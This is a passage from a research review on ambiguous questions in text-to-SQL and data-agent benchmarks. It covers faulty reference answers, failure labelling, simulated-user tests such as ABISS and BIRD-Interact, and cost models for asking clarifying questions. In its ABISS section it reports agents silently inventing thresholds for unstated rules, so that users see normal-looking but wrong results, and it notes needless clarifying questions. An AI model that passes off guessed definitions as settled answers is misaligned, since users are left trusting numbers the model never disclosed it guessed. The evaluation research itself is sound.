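The increase from 25% to 57% applies only to questions selected because the choice matters. These 79 questions are about 5% of the development set, so accepting both interpretations on them would raise a model's total score by only 1.6 points on average. The count of 156 may also be too high, since 58 of the 137 questions failed the manual check. If the 156 failed at the same rate, about 90 would remain, or 6% of the development set. But the program also misses a common kind of open choice, because it can't detect when a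 word could refer to more than one column.

### Open choice or wrong reference?

The figure of 2,260 is hard to defend as a number of accounts. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat a missing `DISTINCT` of this kind as a mistake in the reference query. Xu and colleagues have similar evidence. They collected 34 choices about counting units from failed benchmark answers, and their reviewing models judged that the wording allowed only one unit in 27 of them. A question that asks "how many accounts" may be clear without the word "distinct".

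In either case, BIRD's scoring rejects reasonable answers. But if the reference is wrong, BIRD's maintainers should correct it, and a data agent has nothing to report to the user. Some of the rise from 25% to 57% is therefore probably due to faulty references rather than ambiguity.

In the audit by Jin and colleagues, an AI agent first flagged suspicious examples, and people with SQL expertise then made the final decisions. They found problems in 263 of 498 questions from a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with much longer queries. They marked 78 of the BIRD questions and 18 of the Spider questions as ambiguous, about 15% of those audited in each benchmark. The most common problem in both was a reference query based on a misreading of the data or the schema.

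One question from the audit, about which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, has several problems.

- The database contains several races with that name, so the question could mean one of them or all of them together. This is an open choice.
- The reference query sorts lap times as text, so a lap of 2:05 ranks as slower than one of 11:00, because "2" comes after "1". This is a wrong reference.
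- The reference returns the driver's ID, although the question doesn't specify whether to give an ID or a name. This is an unstated requirement.

A model could also make a plain error, such as reading the wrong lap's time, and it would lose the same point as in the other three cases.

Unstated requirements are easily mistaken for ambiguity. Of the 18 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that Jin and colleagues call ambiguous, seven have an unstated requirement to remove quotation marks from the answer. No user would want an agent to ask about that. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of agents that look up financial figures, has a more serious example. Its best agent made 46 errors, 29 of them by requesting the wrong period. The agent understood the questions, but nobody had documented how the data tool labelled periods, so asking the user to clarify wouldn't have helped.

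Faulty reference answers also affect which system looks best. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and retested 16 agents. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to joint first. The rankings before and after the corrections were only weakly correlated (0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order). A company that picks an agent from the leaderboard may therefore be picking the one that best reproduces the habits and mistakes of the people who wrote the benchmark.

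### Leaving details out on purpose

Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) argue in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* that an open choice in a question is often a normal part of cooperation rather than a defect. People leave out what they expect a competent listener to fill in, and a question that specified everything would be tedious to write.

They call a query cooperative if a system can find at least one valid interpretation from the wording or by reasonable inference. "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" is cooperative, although it doesn't specify the years or which months count as summer. "What is the average temperature?" is uncooperative, because it doesn't specify a place and there is no conventional default.

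A system can fill the gaps in a cooperative query in two ways. It can follow a near-universal convention, such as reading "the highest mountain" as the highest in the world. Or it can choose among several reasonable options when the user leaves that choice to the system. For example, someone who asks about the relationship between two quantities may accept any standard measure of correlation. Gomm and colleagues call a query unambiguous if its wording and conventions leave only one interpretation.

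An audit using this framework covered up to 500 queries from each of 15 datasets of questions about tables, including BIRD and Spider. GPT-5 judged whether each query sufficiently specified its subject, period, place or organisation, goal and method. Only a small fraction of the queries were unambiguous, yet the datasets mostly accept a single answer. Unambiguous queries were especially rare in DA-Code and DA-Eval, two benchmarks of complex data analysis. Queries often specified the calculation but not which data to use.

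GPT-5 labeled the questions under instructions to imagine a researcher who has access to every table in the world and can't ask anything back. By that standard, a question about "the highest-paid employees" fails because it names no company, but an agent connected to one firm's database is already limited to that company. Gomm and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed database supplies much of the missing context. The labels therefore don't show that most questions to a company's agent are ambiguous. They may also be less reliable than they look. An expert agreed with 95% of the labels in a sample of 148, but saw GPT-5's label before deciding whether to correct it.

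"How many active customers did we have in March?" is a good test of the framework. The manager clearly wants a count, "we" refers to the company, and by convention "March" probably means the most recent one. But there is no general convention for what "active" means. The question still counts as cooperative, because "logged in during March" is a valid interpretation.

Whether the manager left "active" undefined on purpose depends on why they are asking. If they want a rough idea of the firm's size, any sensible definition will do, and a clarifying question would waste their time. If the number is going into a report next to February's, the agent has to use the same definition as in February, which the manager may assume it knows, as a colleague would. A manager who has never heard of test accounts can't have decided to let the agent choose how to treat them. Gomm and colleagues themselves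 cite a theory from information science that people can't fully specify what they need because they don't yet know enough about it, which fits poorly with the idea that the gaps are deliberate.

The agent receives the same sentence in all of these cases, so it can't tell from the wording whether it has permission to choose a definition. Even when it does, Gomm and colleagues want it to disclose its choice so that the user can correct it.

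### Why data agents fail

Instead of examining the questions, some researchers start from wrong answers and look for the cause. Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, tested coding agents built on three OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were released between early 2025 and mid-2026. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the record of each failed attempt and assigned it to one of five groups:

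1. misunderstanding the task, or using a poor stand-in for what the user asked about
2. using the wrong data source, table, field or metric
3. mismatching entities, join keys or identifiers
4. filtering, aggregating, ranking or presenting the data incorrectly
5. failing to run a tool or command

Patel and colleagues attribute over 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures to "semantic misinterpretation". They conclude that agents need stored knowledge about a company's data, and they went on to test this. Their figure combines the first three groups, but only the first group and part of the second are likely to contain choices that the question left open. Joining two tables on the wrong identifier, for example, is an error whether or not the question was clear.

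The share of semantic failures can also grow without any increase in their number. If an older model fails 100 times, 40 of them for semantic reasons, and a newer model avoids 40 of the other 60 failures, the semantic share rises from 40% to 67% while the number of semantic failures stays at 40. Patel and colleagues found that tool and execution errors did decline as models improved.

The 60% is even less likely to be mostly ambiguity because one of their two benchmarks, DAB, was checked for ambiguous questions. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), which introduced DAB, reports that its authors solved the questions independently and compared answers. When ambiguous wording caused a disagreement, they rewrote the question until they considered the intended answer clear. They acknowledge that some ambiguity may remain, but when an agent misinterprets a DAB question, it has usually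 misread one that the people who checked it thought was clear.

The same paper has its own analysis of failures on DAB, with different agents and categories. Among completed but wrong answers, it attributes 57% to incorrect implementation, 31% to an incorrect plan and 11% to the wrong data. Its example of an incorrect plan is an agent that averages each book's average rating when it should average the individual reviews. Xu and colleagues' experiment treats the choice between these two averages as open unless the wording settles it.

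#### Failures in queries that ran

*Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (Mahmud and Kandogan, 2026) covers only queries that ran and returned a result. Mahmud and Kandogan wrote 250 analytical requests about finance, human resources and public safety, and kept the 236 that were feasible. An agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the SQL. They inspected the queries by hand, found that 153 of the 236 (65%) did not calculate what the request meant, and assigned each failure to one main class.

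| Class | Share of the 153 | Request | What the agent calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 28% | severe collisions | collisions with at least 10 injured |
| Process over time | 26% | sustained negative balance | any balance below zero |
| Policy | 19% | reportable incidents | incidents above a threshold guessed from the data |
| Role of a column | 14% | most demanding job titles | job titles that appear most often |
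| Quantity | 13% | total amount paid back | a sum that counts the loan principal twice |

These are different kinds of problem. Counting the principal twice and treating frequent job titles as demanding ones are plain errors. "Reportable" depends on an unstated requirement, an official rule that the agent can't see. "Severe" is an open choice, and ten injured is one possible cutoff. For a "sustained" negative balance, the agent made an error by ignoring the word, but even a careful analyst would have to choose how many days count as sustained.

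Mahmud and Kandogan's suggested corrections can be debatable too. For "unusually large withdrawals", they would replace a fixed limit of 10,000 with a limit two standard deviations above the average. That adapts to the data, but a bank could just as reasonably choose three standard deviations or the top 1%. When a request has several reasonable interpretations, whether a query counts as a failure depends partly on which one the reviewer had in mind.

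Mahmud and Kandogan found similar rates on existing questions from BIRD, with failures on 19 of 31 financial questions and 88 of 130 labelled as challenging. This makes it less likely that the 65% rate comes only from how they phrased their own requests. But all the tests used the same older model, and they give no figure for how often two reviewers agreed. The study is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as an estimate of how often current agents fail.

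Other studies report different shares. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) manually analyzes 200 failures by agents that have to find data files and write code. *DataSpace* (2026) traces 136 failures of Grok 4.5, most of which occurred in producing the final table. In 60 cases, the agent had the needed result but added or left out columns.

| Study | Agent or model | Who assigned the causes | Category closest to misunderstanding the question | Share |
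|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | semantic misinterpretation, including wrong tables and join keys | over 60% |
| *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* | three agents | GPT-5, using categories defined by people | incorrect plan | 31% |
| *DataSpace* | Grok 4.5 | the researchers | task specification and intent | 23% |
| *CODA-BENCH* | GPT-5.5 | the researchers | task understanding | 16.5% |

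The audits cover different agents and tasks, so there is no reason to expect identical numbers. Their categories differ at least as much, and none of them isolates the choices a question leaves open.

### When two labellers disagree

Labellers often disagree about why an answer failed, even when they use the same categories for the same failures. Xu and colleagues tested this on development questions that a model had answered wrongly as worded but correctly when given the exact description. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned one cause to each question, such as an open choice, an unstated requirement, the wrong output columns or random variation between runs. GPT-6 Sol then labelled the same questions from the same evidence and chose the same cause for 53% of them.

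Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.44, which implies that chance alone would produce about 16% agreement. The labels are therefore informative, but the labellers differed on almost half of the questions.

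The labellers disagreed widely on ambiguity in particular. Opus attributed 16 failures to an open choice and GPT-6 Sol attributed 35, so the share of failures due to ambiguity more than doubles depending on the labeller, for the same questions and answers. DAB reports similar agreement between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, with kappas of 0.42 to 0.46 for the main causes. The share of incorrect plans was 31% with GPT-5's labels and 42% with GPT-5.4's. A person who checked 30 of GPT-5's labels agreed exactly with 20. DAB therefore uses the labels to compare how common the causes are, and advises against reading them as exact shares.

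A claim that ambiguity causes a particular percentage of failures, such as 20% or 60%, is therefore much less certain than it sounds. If only one person labelled the failures and nobody checked agreement, the percentage may depend more on the categories than on the agent. Better labels would still miss cases where the agent silently chose an interpretation that happened to match the reference query, because those answers count as correct. On the 79 BIRD questions, all 80 answers that scored a point were such cases, except any where the model mentioned its choice, which the scoring doesn't record.

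## Simulated conversations in which the agent may ask

On an ordinary benchmark, an agent that asks "Do you count test accounts?" scores zero, because nobody is there to reply. Some researchers, including Dutta and colleagues, therefore use a language model to simulate the user. The agent can write a query, ask a clarifying question or decline to answer. Researchers can then see whether it misses an ambiguity, notices it and answers anyway, or asks and then misuses the reply.

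ABISS, the benchmark by Sullutrone and colleagues, separates these failures most thoroughly. They ran it on nine open models with 7 to 125 billion parameters and on Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### How a conversation in ABISS works

Three of the open models, GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, wrote the questions for 22 databases, half from BIRD and half from Spider. Ten automatic checks then removed more than 60% of the questions. The remaining questions are of three types, shown here with examples from a university's database.

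| Type | Kinds | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 2 | "Which students are older than 18?" | write the query |
| Ambiguous | 7 | "List recent courses" | ask |
| Unanswerable | 4 | "List the administrative staff in the engineering department", with no staff in the database | explain what is missing |

The test has the same number of questions of each kind, for a total of 988 in the BIRD version and 1,066 in the Spider version. Seven of the thirteen kinds are ambiguous, so more than half of the questions are ambiguous.

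Each ambiguous question appears twice, with a different simulated user each time. For "List the professors and students in engineering", one user wants every professor but only the engineering students, and the other wants both groups from engineering.

A conversation runs as follows:

1. The agent receives the question, the schema with sample rows and any accompanying note. Its instructions describe the three question types and the right response to each.
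2. It returns SQL, a clarifying question or an explanation of why it can't answer. SQL or an explanation ends the conversation.
3. If the agent asks, three models vote on whether its question addresses the ambiguity. If it does, one of them replies from a hidden note that states the user's meaning. If the agent asks about a side issue, such as the sort order, the reply draws on parts of the reference query. Any other question gets a fixed refusal.
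4. After three clarifying questions, the agent must answer or decline.

Sullutrone and colleagues added two control runs. For a lower bound, they made the agent respond at once. For an upper bound, they opened the conversation with a clarifying question and a reply that explained what the user meant. They also varied what the agent knew about the question's category, giving it the correct category, its own earlier guess, or only the general instructions.

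### What a reply is worth

The percentages below are execution accuracy on the ambiguous questions, averaged over the ten models.

| Condition | BIRD version | Spider version |
|---|---|---|
| Must respond at once, correct category given | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| May ask, own guess at the category | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| May ask, correct category given | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| User's meaning supplied in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

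The lower bound is lower than guessing would give. An agent that always picked one interpretation and wrote perfect SQL would satisfy one of the two users and score 50%. But the agents in this control knew the question was ambiguous, and many declined to answer. The four largest open models declined 58–60% of the time. The rise from 20.3% to 64.6% therefore overstates the gain for a company whose agent currently guesses.

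The upper bound is well below 100%, partly because the models write incorrect SQL and partly because some reference queries are wrong. Two experts judged 92.5% of the sampled reference queries correct in the Spider version, but only 73.8% in the BIRD version.

Models rarely have trouble using a reply. After the simulated user answered a relevant question, they scored only 1.8 to 2.8 points below their accuracy on the same conversations with the user's meaning supplied. Most of the loss came from conversations in which the agent didn't ask. When the models did not have the correct category, those conversations accounted for 13 to 15 of the 16 to 18 points between the dialogue and the upper bound. Asking also changed the ranking. Qwen3.8-Flash scored below GPT-OSS and Nemotron when all three were given the user's meaning, but above them in dialogue, where it asked in 96% of conversations.

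The first question usually decides the outcome. Agents that got a relevant reply needed 1.01 questions on average to get it. A relevant reply came later in only 7% of conversations that began with a question about a side issue, and in 17% of those that began with an irrelevant question. About a quarter of the queries that agents wrote right after these misdirected exchanges matched the wrong interpretation. A manager who has just told an agent how to sort a list could easily assume that it has also understood which customers to include.

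ABISS accepts extra columns in a result, so an agent can sometimes satisfy both users without asking. If a question could refer to either of two similar columns, the agent can return both, which accounted for 30% of the correct answers to such questions. Whether this would help a manager depends on how clearly the answer labels the two columns, which ABISS doesn't test.

### When models ask

The correct category raises the rate of asking by almost 30 percentage points.

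| What the agent knows | Asks on ambiguous questions (BIRD / Spider) | Asks on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| The correct category | 87.7% / 91.8% | 3–4% |
| Only the general instructions | 59.9% / 63.5% | 4–7% (four largest open models), 22–27% (five smaller ones) |

The averages on ambiguous questions combine models that asked at very different rates. With only the general instructions, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked for clarification on about 44% of the ambiguous questions, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 75–81%. Claude Haiku 5.5 asked on 54–57%.

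Sullutrone and colleagues had the models classify each question before the conversation. The models labelled about half of the ambiguous questions answerable, but correctly classified 98–99% of the answerable questions and 85–89% of the unanswerable ones. When they got the type right, they also got the kind right about 90% of the time.

Models usually recognised vague words, conflicting definitions and references such as "my" easily. Grammatical ambiguities, such as "professors and students in engineering", were the hardest, and models recognised them in at most a quarter of conversations. Models should therefore notice the ambiguity in "active customers" more readily than in "managers and analysts in Berlin". None of the seven kinds of ambiguity concerns ties, counting units or missing values. Xu and colleagues found that models almost never report ties and often miss counting units, so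 models may ask about such problems less often than they asked in ABISS.

Showing a model a wrong label is worse than showing it none. When models had classified an ambiguous question as answerable and then saw that label, they asked for clarification in 15% of conversations, compared with 80% on the same questions with the correct label. Haiku's rate was 3.0% with its own wrong label and 59.6% with the correct one. The smaller open models asked on 18% of the questions they had misclassified when they saw their own labels, but on 45–47% of the same questions when they saw no label. A company that puts a separate ambiguity detector in front of its agent therefore risks suppressing questions that the agent would have asked on its own.

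Ambiguous questions may be rare in a company, in which case a large share of an agent's clarifying questions could be needless even if it seldom asks about clear ones. With only the general instructions, the four largest open models start with a clarifying question on about 60% of ambiguous questions and 4–7% of clear ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, these models would ask about 60 useful clarifying questions and 36 to 63 needless ones, so 38–51% of their clarifying questions would be needless. For the five smaller models, the share would be more than 75%.

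#### A shared default

Models that answer without asking tend to choose the same interpretation. Sullutrone and colleagues looked at 259 ambiguous questions on which at least five models leaned towards one of the two interpretations. On average, 94% of those models leaned the same way, compared with the 64% expected from random choices. Models were also less likely to ask when at least 90% of the immediate answers took the same interpretation, skipping the clarifying question in 51% of those conversations and 22% of the others.

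This could be a fault or good judgment. If nearly every manager who types the sentence means the default, an agent is right not to ask. ABISS can't distinguish the two cases because it gives each interpretation exactly one user, which treats the interpretations as equally likely. It therefore overstates the harm of not asking when a question has a sensible default. But a particular company may not use the default that ten models share, and checking the answer with a second model would probably not reveal the difference.

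#### Guessing at a missing rule

Models often guess when a question depends on an official rule that they can't see. With only the general instructions, they answered with SQL on about a third of the questions that were missing either such a rule or a necessary link between tables. In one query, the model assumed that a "gold badge" requires a reputation of at least 1,000. Across all runs, 64% of the SQL answers to missing-rule questions contained a number that appeared neither in the question nor in the accompanying note. Of these, 78% returned rows, so the user would have seen a normal-looking result.

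When the models asked a clarifying question about an unanswerable request, they ended with SQL in 51% of conversations, compared with 24% on the same requests when they had to respond at once. The simulated user had only refused to help, but the models seem to have treated the refusal as permission to choose for themselves. A real manager might at least have told them that the finance team keeps the definition.

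### Several ambiguities and a limited number of questions

Like Xu and colleagues' request sets, ABISS tests one ambiguity at a time. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that contain several. Twelve annotators took clear tasks from the benchmark LiveSQLBench and made them ambiguous. The full set of 600 tasks has about four ambiguities per task. Some come from vague wording, such as "elderly people", and others concern details such as the number of decimals.

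The annotators also removed entries from the documentation, leaving gaps like those in a company's incomplete data dictionary. In one example, the meaning of "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, which depends on two other measures. Without the AVS entry, the agent has to ask how to calculate the score.

Of the 600 tasks, 410 are business-intelligence requests and 190 change the database, for example by inserting or deleting records. Each task has a follow-up request, which the agent sees only after it has solved the first.

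The agent has a budget for questions. In the version with a fixed conversation format, the number of clarifying questions it may ask is

$$\tau = m + \lambda,$$

where *m* is the number of ambiguities that the annotators recorded and *λ* stands for the user's patience, normally 3. A task with four ambiguities therefore allows seven questions. In the more open version, the agent chooses among nine actions, such as reading documentation, running a query or asking the user. Each action has a price, and the total budget is

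$$B = 6 + 2m + 2\lambda,$$

or 20 units for the same task. The agent can see what remains. Asking the user and submitting a final query are the two most expensive actions, but together they made up 61% of everything the agents did. The agents spent comparatively little on reading the documentation and schema.

The first results, for models from 2025, were low. The table gives three of the seven models.

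| Model | Fixed format: first request | Fixed format: whole task | Open format: first request | Open format: whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |

The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also titled *BIRD-INTERACT*, reports the same results for GPT-5. Business-intelligence requests were harder than changes to the database, and no model solved more than 19% of the first ones in either format. Models have improved a great deal since these 2025 results, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

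Agents can score low on such tasks even if they often ask. If an agent has an 80% chance of resolving each of four independent ambiguities correctly, it gets all four right only 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 41% of the time. It must then still write a long query without a mistake.

Huo and colleagues tried to separate the effects of poor questions from those of poor SQL. They gave GPT-5 the clarifying exchanges that two other models, Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini, had conducted on the same tasks. GPT-5's success rate rose significantly with either set, so its own questions had caused some of its failures. In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept improving as the researchers allowed it more turns.

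Every first request in BIRD-Interact needs clarification, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent also asks unnecessary questions when a request is clear. An agent that started every conversation with a question would look good on this benchmark but could be very frustrating to use at work.

### Agents on other tasks

ABISS instructs the agent to ask when a question is ambiguous. Two studies of other kinds of work suggest that agents may ask much less without such instructions.

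#### The software around the model

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 48 office and computing tasks, such as merging data, scheduling meetings and repairing software. For each task they wrote a complete version and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They combined five models with four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools) and recorded 20,160 runs.

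In one task close to a data agent's work, the agent has to read a sales policy and transaction rows, calculate totals by region and write a report. The complete request names the authoritative source, while the ambiguous one refers only to "the available task sources". Across all tasks with ambiguous context, success fell from 76.5% to 27.8%, but agents asked for clarification in only 11.7% of runs. They asked in 13.2% when the goal was ambiguous and in 31.8% when it was missing. Agents apparently find it easier to notice that a request gives them nothing to do than that they could carry it out in two ways.

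The harness affected the rate of asking as well as the model. These are averages over the six incomplete versions:

| Harness | All five models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10.7% | 8.9% | 13.1% |
| NanoBot | 9.5% | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| NullClaw | 26.6% | 47.3% | 10.5% |
| OpenClaw | 8.5% | 3.0% | 19.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked sixteen times as often with NullClaw as with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked about half as often. A company therefore can't use tests of the same model in other software to predict how often its agent will ask. However, much of the difference between harnesses comes from NullClaw. Without it, the averages vary more between models than between harnesses.

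Nobody replied to the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate the effect of replies, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. By this estimate, success with missing goals would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. Success with ambiguous context would rise only from 27.8% to 34.4%, because few agents asked in those runs. The method assumes perfect replies and can't show how the agents would have behaved with a real person present.

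#### Asking, assuming or not noticing

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined what these agents do when a request lacks details. They first studied how three junior researchers had reworded their requests after a disappointing report. The three had most often left out the scope, such as a period or population, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from the requests in three existing benchmarks.

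GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses into three groups, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 (kappa = 0.92). The ranges below cover the three benchmarks, with each request stripped of any of the three kinds of detail it contained.

| Agent | Asks | States an assumption | Shows no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
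| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The reports answered a different question from the one originally asked. For example, one request was about using nebulised tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the words about the operation, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and the report's score against the original request fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the two agents that cite sources, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. Checking the references would therefore not have revealed the problem, just as a manager can't tell whether a query answers the right question by checking that it runs.

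In three of four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness. This doesn't mean that stating an assumption makes a report worse, because agents may state assumptions mainly when the gap is large, and a large gap lowers the score anyway. The scoring also compares the report with the original request, so it gives no credit for warning the reader that the agent might have misunderstood.

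The finding that agents seldom ask unless told to do so probably carries over to company data, since Dutta and colleagues saw the same with database questions. The percentages don't carry over well. A request without its scope is often just a broader request, and a broad report is a fair response to it, whereas a data agent has to turn "active customers" into one number or several. DR Tulu also couldn't hold a multi-turn conversation, which may explain why it hardly ever asked. A data agent works with a fixed schema and company documents, so it can more easily find out which interpretations exist.

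### How far to trust a simulated user

A simulated user always has a definite interpretation of its question. In ABISS, a hidden note gives it one of two interpretations, which it states as soon as the agent asks the right question. A real manager who has never heard of test accounts might reply "whatever we normally do", or pick an option without understanding it. Sullutrone and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user never gives a vague or mistaken reply, changes the subject or revises the request. The small gap between performance after a relevant reply and the upper bound is therefore close to a best case.

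A simulated user also never gives up. BIRD-Interact defines "patience" as a fixed number of turns, and every question uses one turn, however foolish or useful it is. In ABISS, needless questions on clear requests had no measurable effect on accuracy, because the score depends only on the final answer. The score doesn't account for the manager's time or the chance that the manager gives up and asks a colleague.

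Other simplifications exaggerate the harm done when an agent doesn't ask. In ABISS, the conversation ends when the agent writes its query, so the user can't object to the result. In practice, a manager who expects about 400 customers and sees 4,000 will probably ask why. But a manager can catch the error this way only if they roughly know the right number and the wrong definition gives a noticeably different one.

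The language model that plays the user can also make mistakes. Huo and colleagues found that ordinary simulated users often answered questions they should have refused, such as attempts to obtain the reference query, with failure rates of up to 67%. The rate fell to as little as 2.7% when the simulated user had to classify the agent's question before replying within limits. ABISS uses a similar procedure. In a manual check of 220 replies, two annotators found no leaked SQL and about 95% correct classifications. Most of the errors were refusals of questions that deserved an answer, so the results slightly understate the value of asking.

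Some of the ambiguities are unnatural. Two experts examined 35 ambiguous questions from each version of ABISS and asked whether a person could naturally mean either interpretation. They decided that three of the BIRD questions and eight of the Spider questions failed this test. An agent that answers such a question without asking has done what most people would want, but it loses a point for one of the two users. Scores also depend on which model writes the questions. When Qwen3.5 alone wrote and checked a new set of questions and played the user, its accuracy with the correct category rose by 6.8 points, while GPT-OSS and Nemotron lost 1.6 and 4.3. A further run showed that the gain came from the questions and not from the simulated user.

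Huo and colleagues compared their simulated user with people by having human experts play the user in 100 tasks with all seven models. The models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with the simulated user, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary simulated user. This supports using the better simulated user to rank agents, though seven models is a small sample. The correlation doesn't show whether the success rates themselves are similar, because it would be just as high if every agent did 20 points worse with people. The experts were also working through prepared tasks, so they knew what their questions were supposed to mean.

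## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

ABISS and BIRD-Interact don't realistically model the burden of asking questions, which take up a manager's time at work. A question is worth that time only if the agent might otherwise give a wrong answer and the error would matter.

### What four responses cost

Suppose a question has two interpretations, and the probability that the user means the one the agent favours is *p*. In this made-up example, a wrong answer that nobody catches wastes 30 minutes of the user's time, answering a clarifying question takes 3 minutes, and comparing two labelled answers takes 1 minute. If the agent states its assumption, the user catches half of the wrong answers, and each one caught takes 3 minutes to correct.

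| Response | Expected cost | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent answer | 30(1 − *p*) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Stated assumption | (½ × 30 + ½ × 3)(1 − *p*) | 3.3 | 0.825 |
| Clarifying question | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *p* = 0.8, showing two answers is the best option, and asking a question is slightly better than stating an assumption. At *p* = 0.95, stating an assumption is the best of the four options and asking is the worst. With these figures, stating an assumption is better than asking once *p* exceeds 0.82, and better than showing two answers once *p* exceeds 0.94.

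A silent answer is never the best option in the table because the figures leave out the time it takes to read a stated assumption. If reading it takes 12 seconds, a silent answer is better than stating the assumption when *p* is above 0.985. An agent therefore doesn't need to mention a near-universal convention, such as that "between 10 and 20" includes 10.

Users can read two answers faster than they can answer a clarifying question, so when a request has only two interpretations, showing both answers is always better than asking. Xu and colleagues also found that in simulated conversations, showing the answers took fewer user turns than asking. Asking can be faster when there are many interpretations. For example, "active customers in March" has ten. If each answer after the first takes a minute to read, showing all ten adds 9 minutes, while asking two questions, one about the rule for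 "active" and one about test accounts, adds 6.

When a question involves many choices with strong defaults, the agent does better to state its assumptions than to ask. With five independent choices, each at *p* = 0.95, the agent gets all five right 77% of the time. Stating the assumptions takes about 3.7 minutes, compared with 15 for asking five questions and 31 for giving all 32 possible answers. The 3.7-minute estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the user spots a wrong item in a list of five assumptions as easily as a single wrong assumption.

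Asking is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. Suppose the number is going into a report to investors and an undetected error would lose 300 minutes. At *p* = 0.95, a silent answer then loses 15 minutes on average and a stated assumption 7.6, while a question still takes 3. The agent would need to be 98% sure before stating an assumption beat asking. Giving two answers still takes 1 minute, but only if the manager picks the right one. If managers pick wrongly 1 percentage point more often from two numbers than in reply to a question, that adds 3 minutes on average, and asking takes less time overall.

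The result also depends heavily on how often users notice errors. If they noticed every error, stating an assumption would add only 0.6 minutes at *p* = 0.8, less than any other response.

### The value of information

Decision theorists call the benefit of a question its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to AI agents. Let *b* be the agent's probabilities for the interpretations, and *V*(*b*) the expected value of the best response it can give now. A reply *y* to the question *q* changes the probabilities to *b<sub>y</sub>*. The value of the question is

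$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b),$$

and the agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose that the agent in the example can't show two answers. At *p* = 0.8, its best response without asking is a stated assumption, with an expected cost of 3.3 minutes. A correct reply lowers that to zero, so the question is worth 3.3 minutes and costs 3. *CATWAY* (2026) derives the same condition for robots that receive unclear instructions.

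A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent's confidence is below a fixed threshold, but the right threshold depends on the penalties involved. Dong and colleagues compared simple rules like this one in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. At the lowest penalty per question, 0.01, the best simple rule for Gemini 2.5 Flash was to keep asking until the model was 90% confident. At 0.05, the best rule was to ask five questions every time, and at 0.20 it was to ask none.

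The value-of-information agent needed no such tuning and beat the best simpler rule at the three lowest question penalties, scoring 5.01 to 3.65 at a penalty of 0.05, for example. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored zero. With correct probabilities, the agent would score at least zero on average, so the model's estimates probably overstated how useful its questions were. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diagnoses. Data agents have the same problem, since models often misclassify ambiguous questions as clear.

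In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also accounted for the possibility that the user corrects a wrong answer. They tested their method, REVOIR, on ambiguous general-knowledge questions with a simulated user. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods tested. Longer reasoning didn't produce the same judgment in GPT-5.4 mini. Without an explicit calculation, that model asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings.

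Unlike the simulated user in this experiment, a manager who sees only a number usually can't tell when the agent has misinterpreted the question. An agent can therefore rely on corrections only if its answer also states its interpretation.

### Expected information gain

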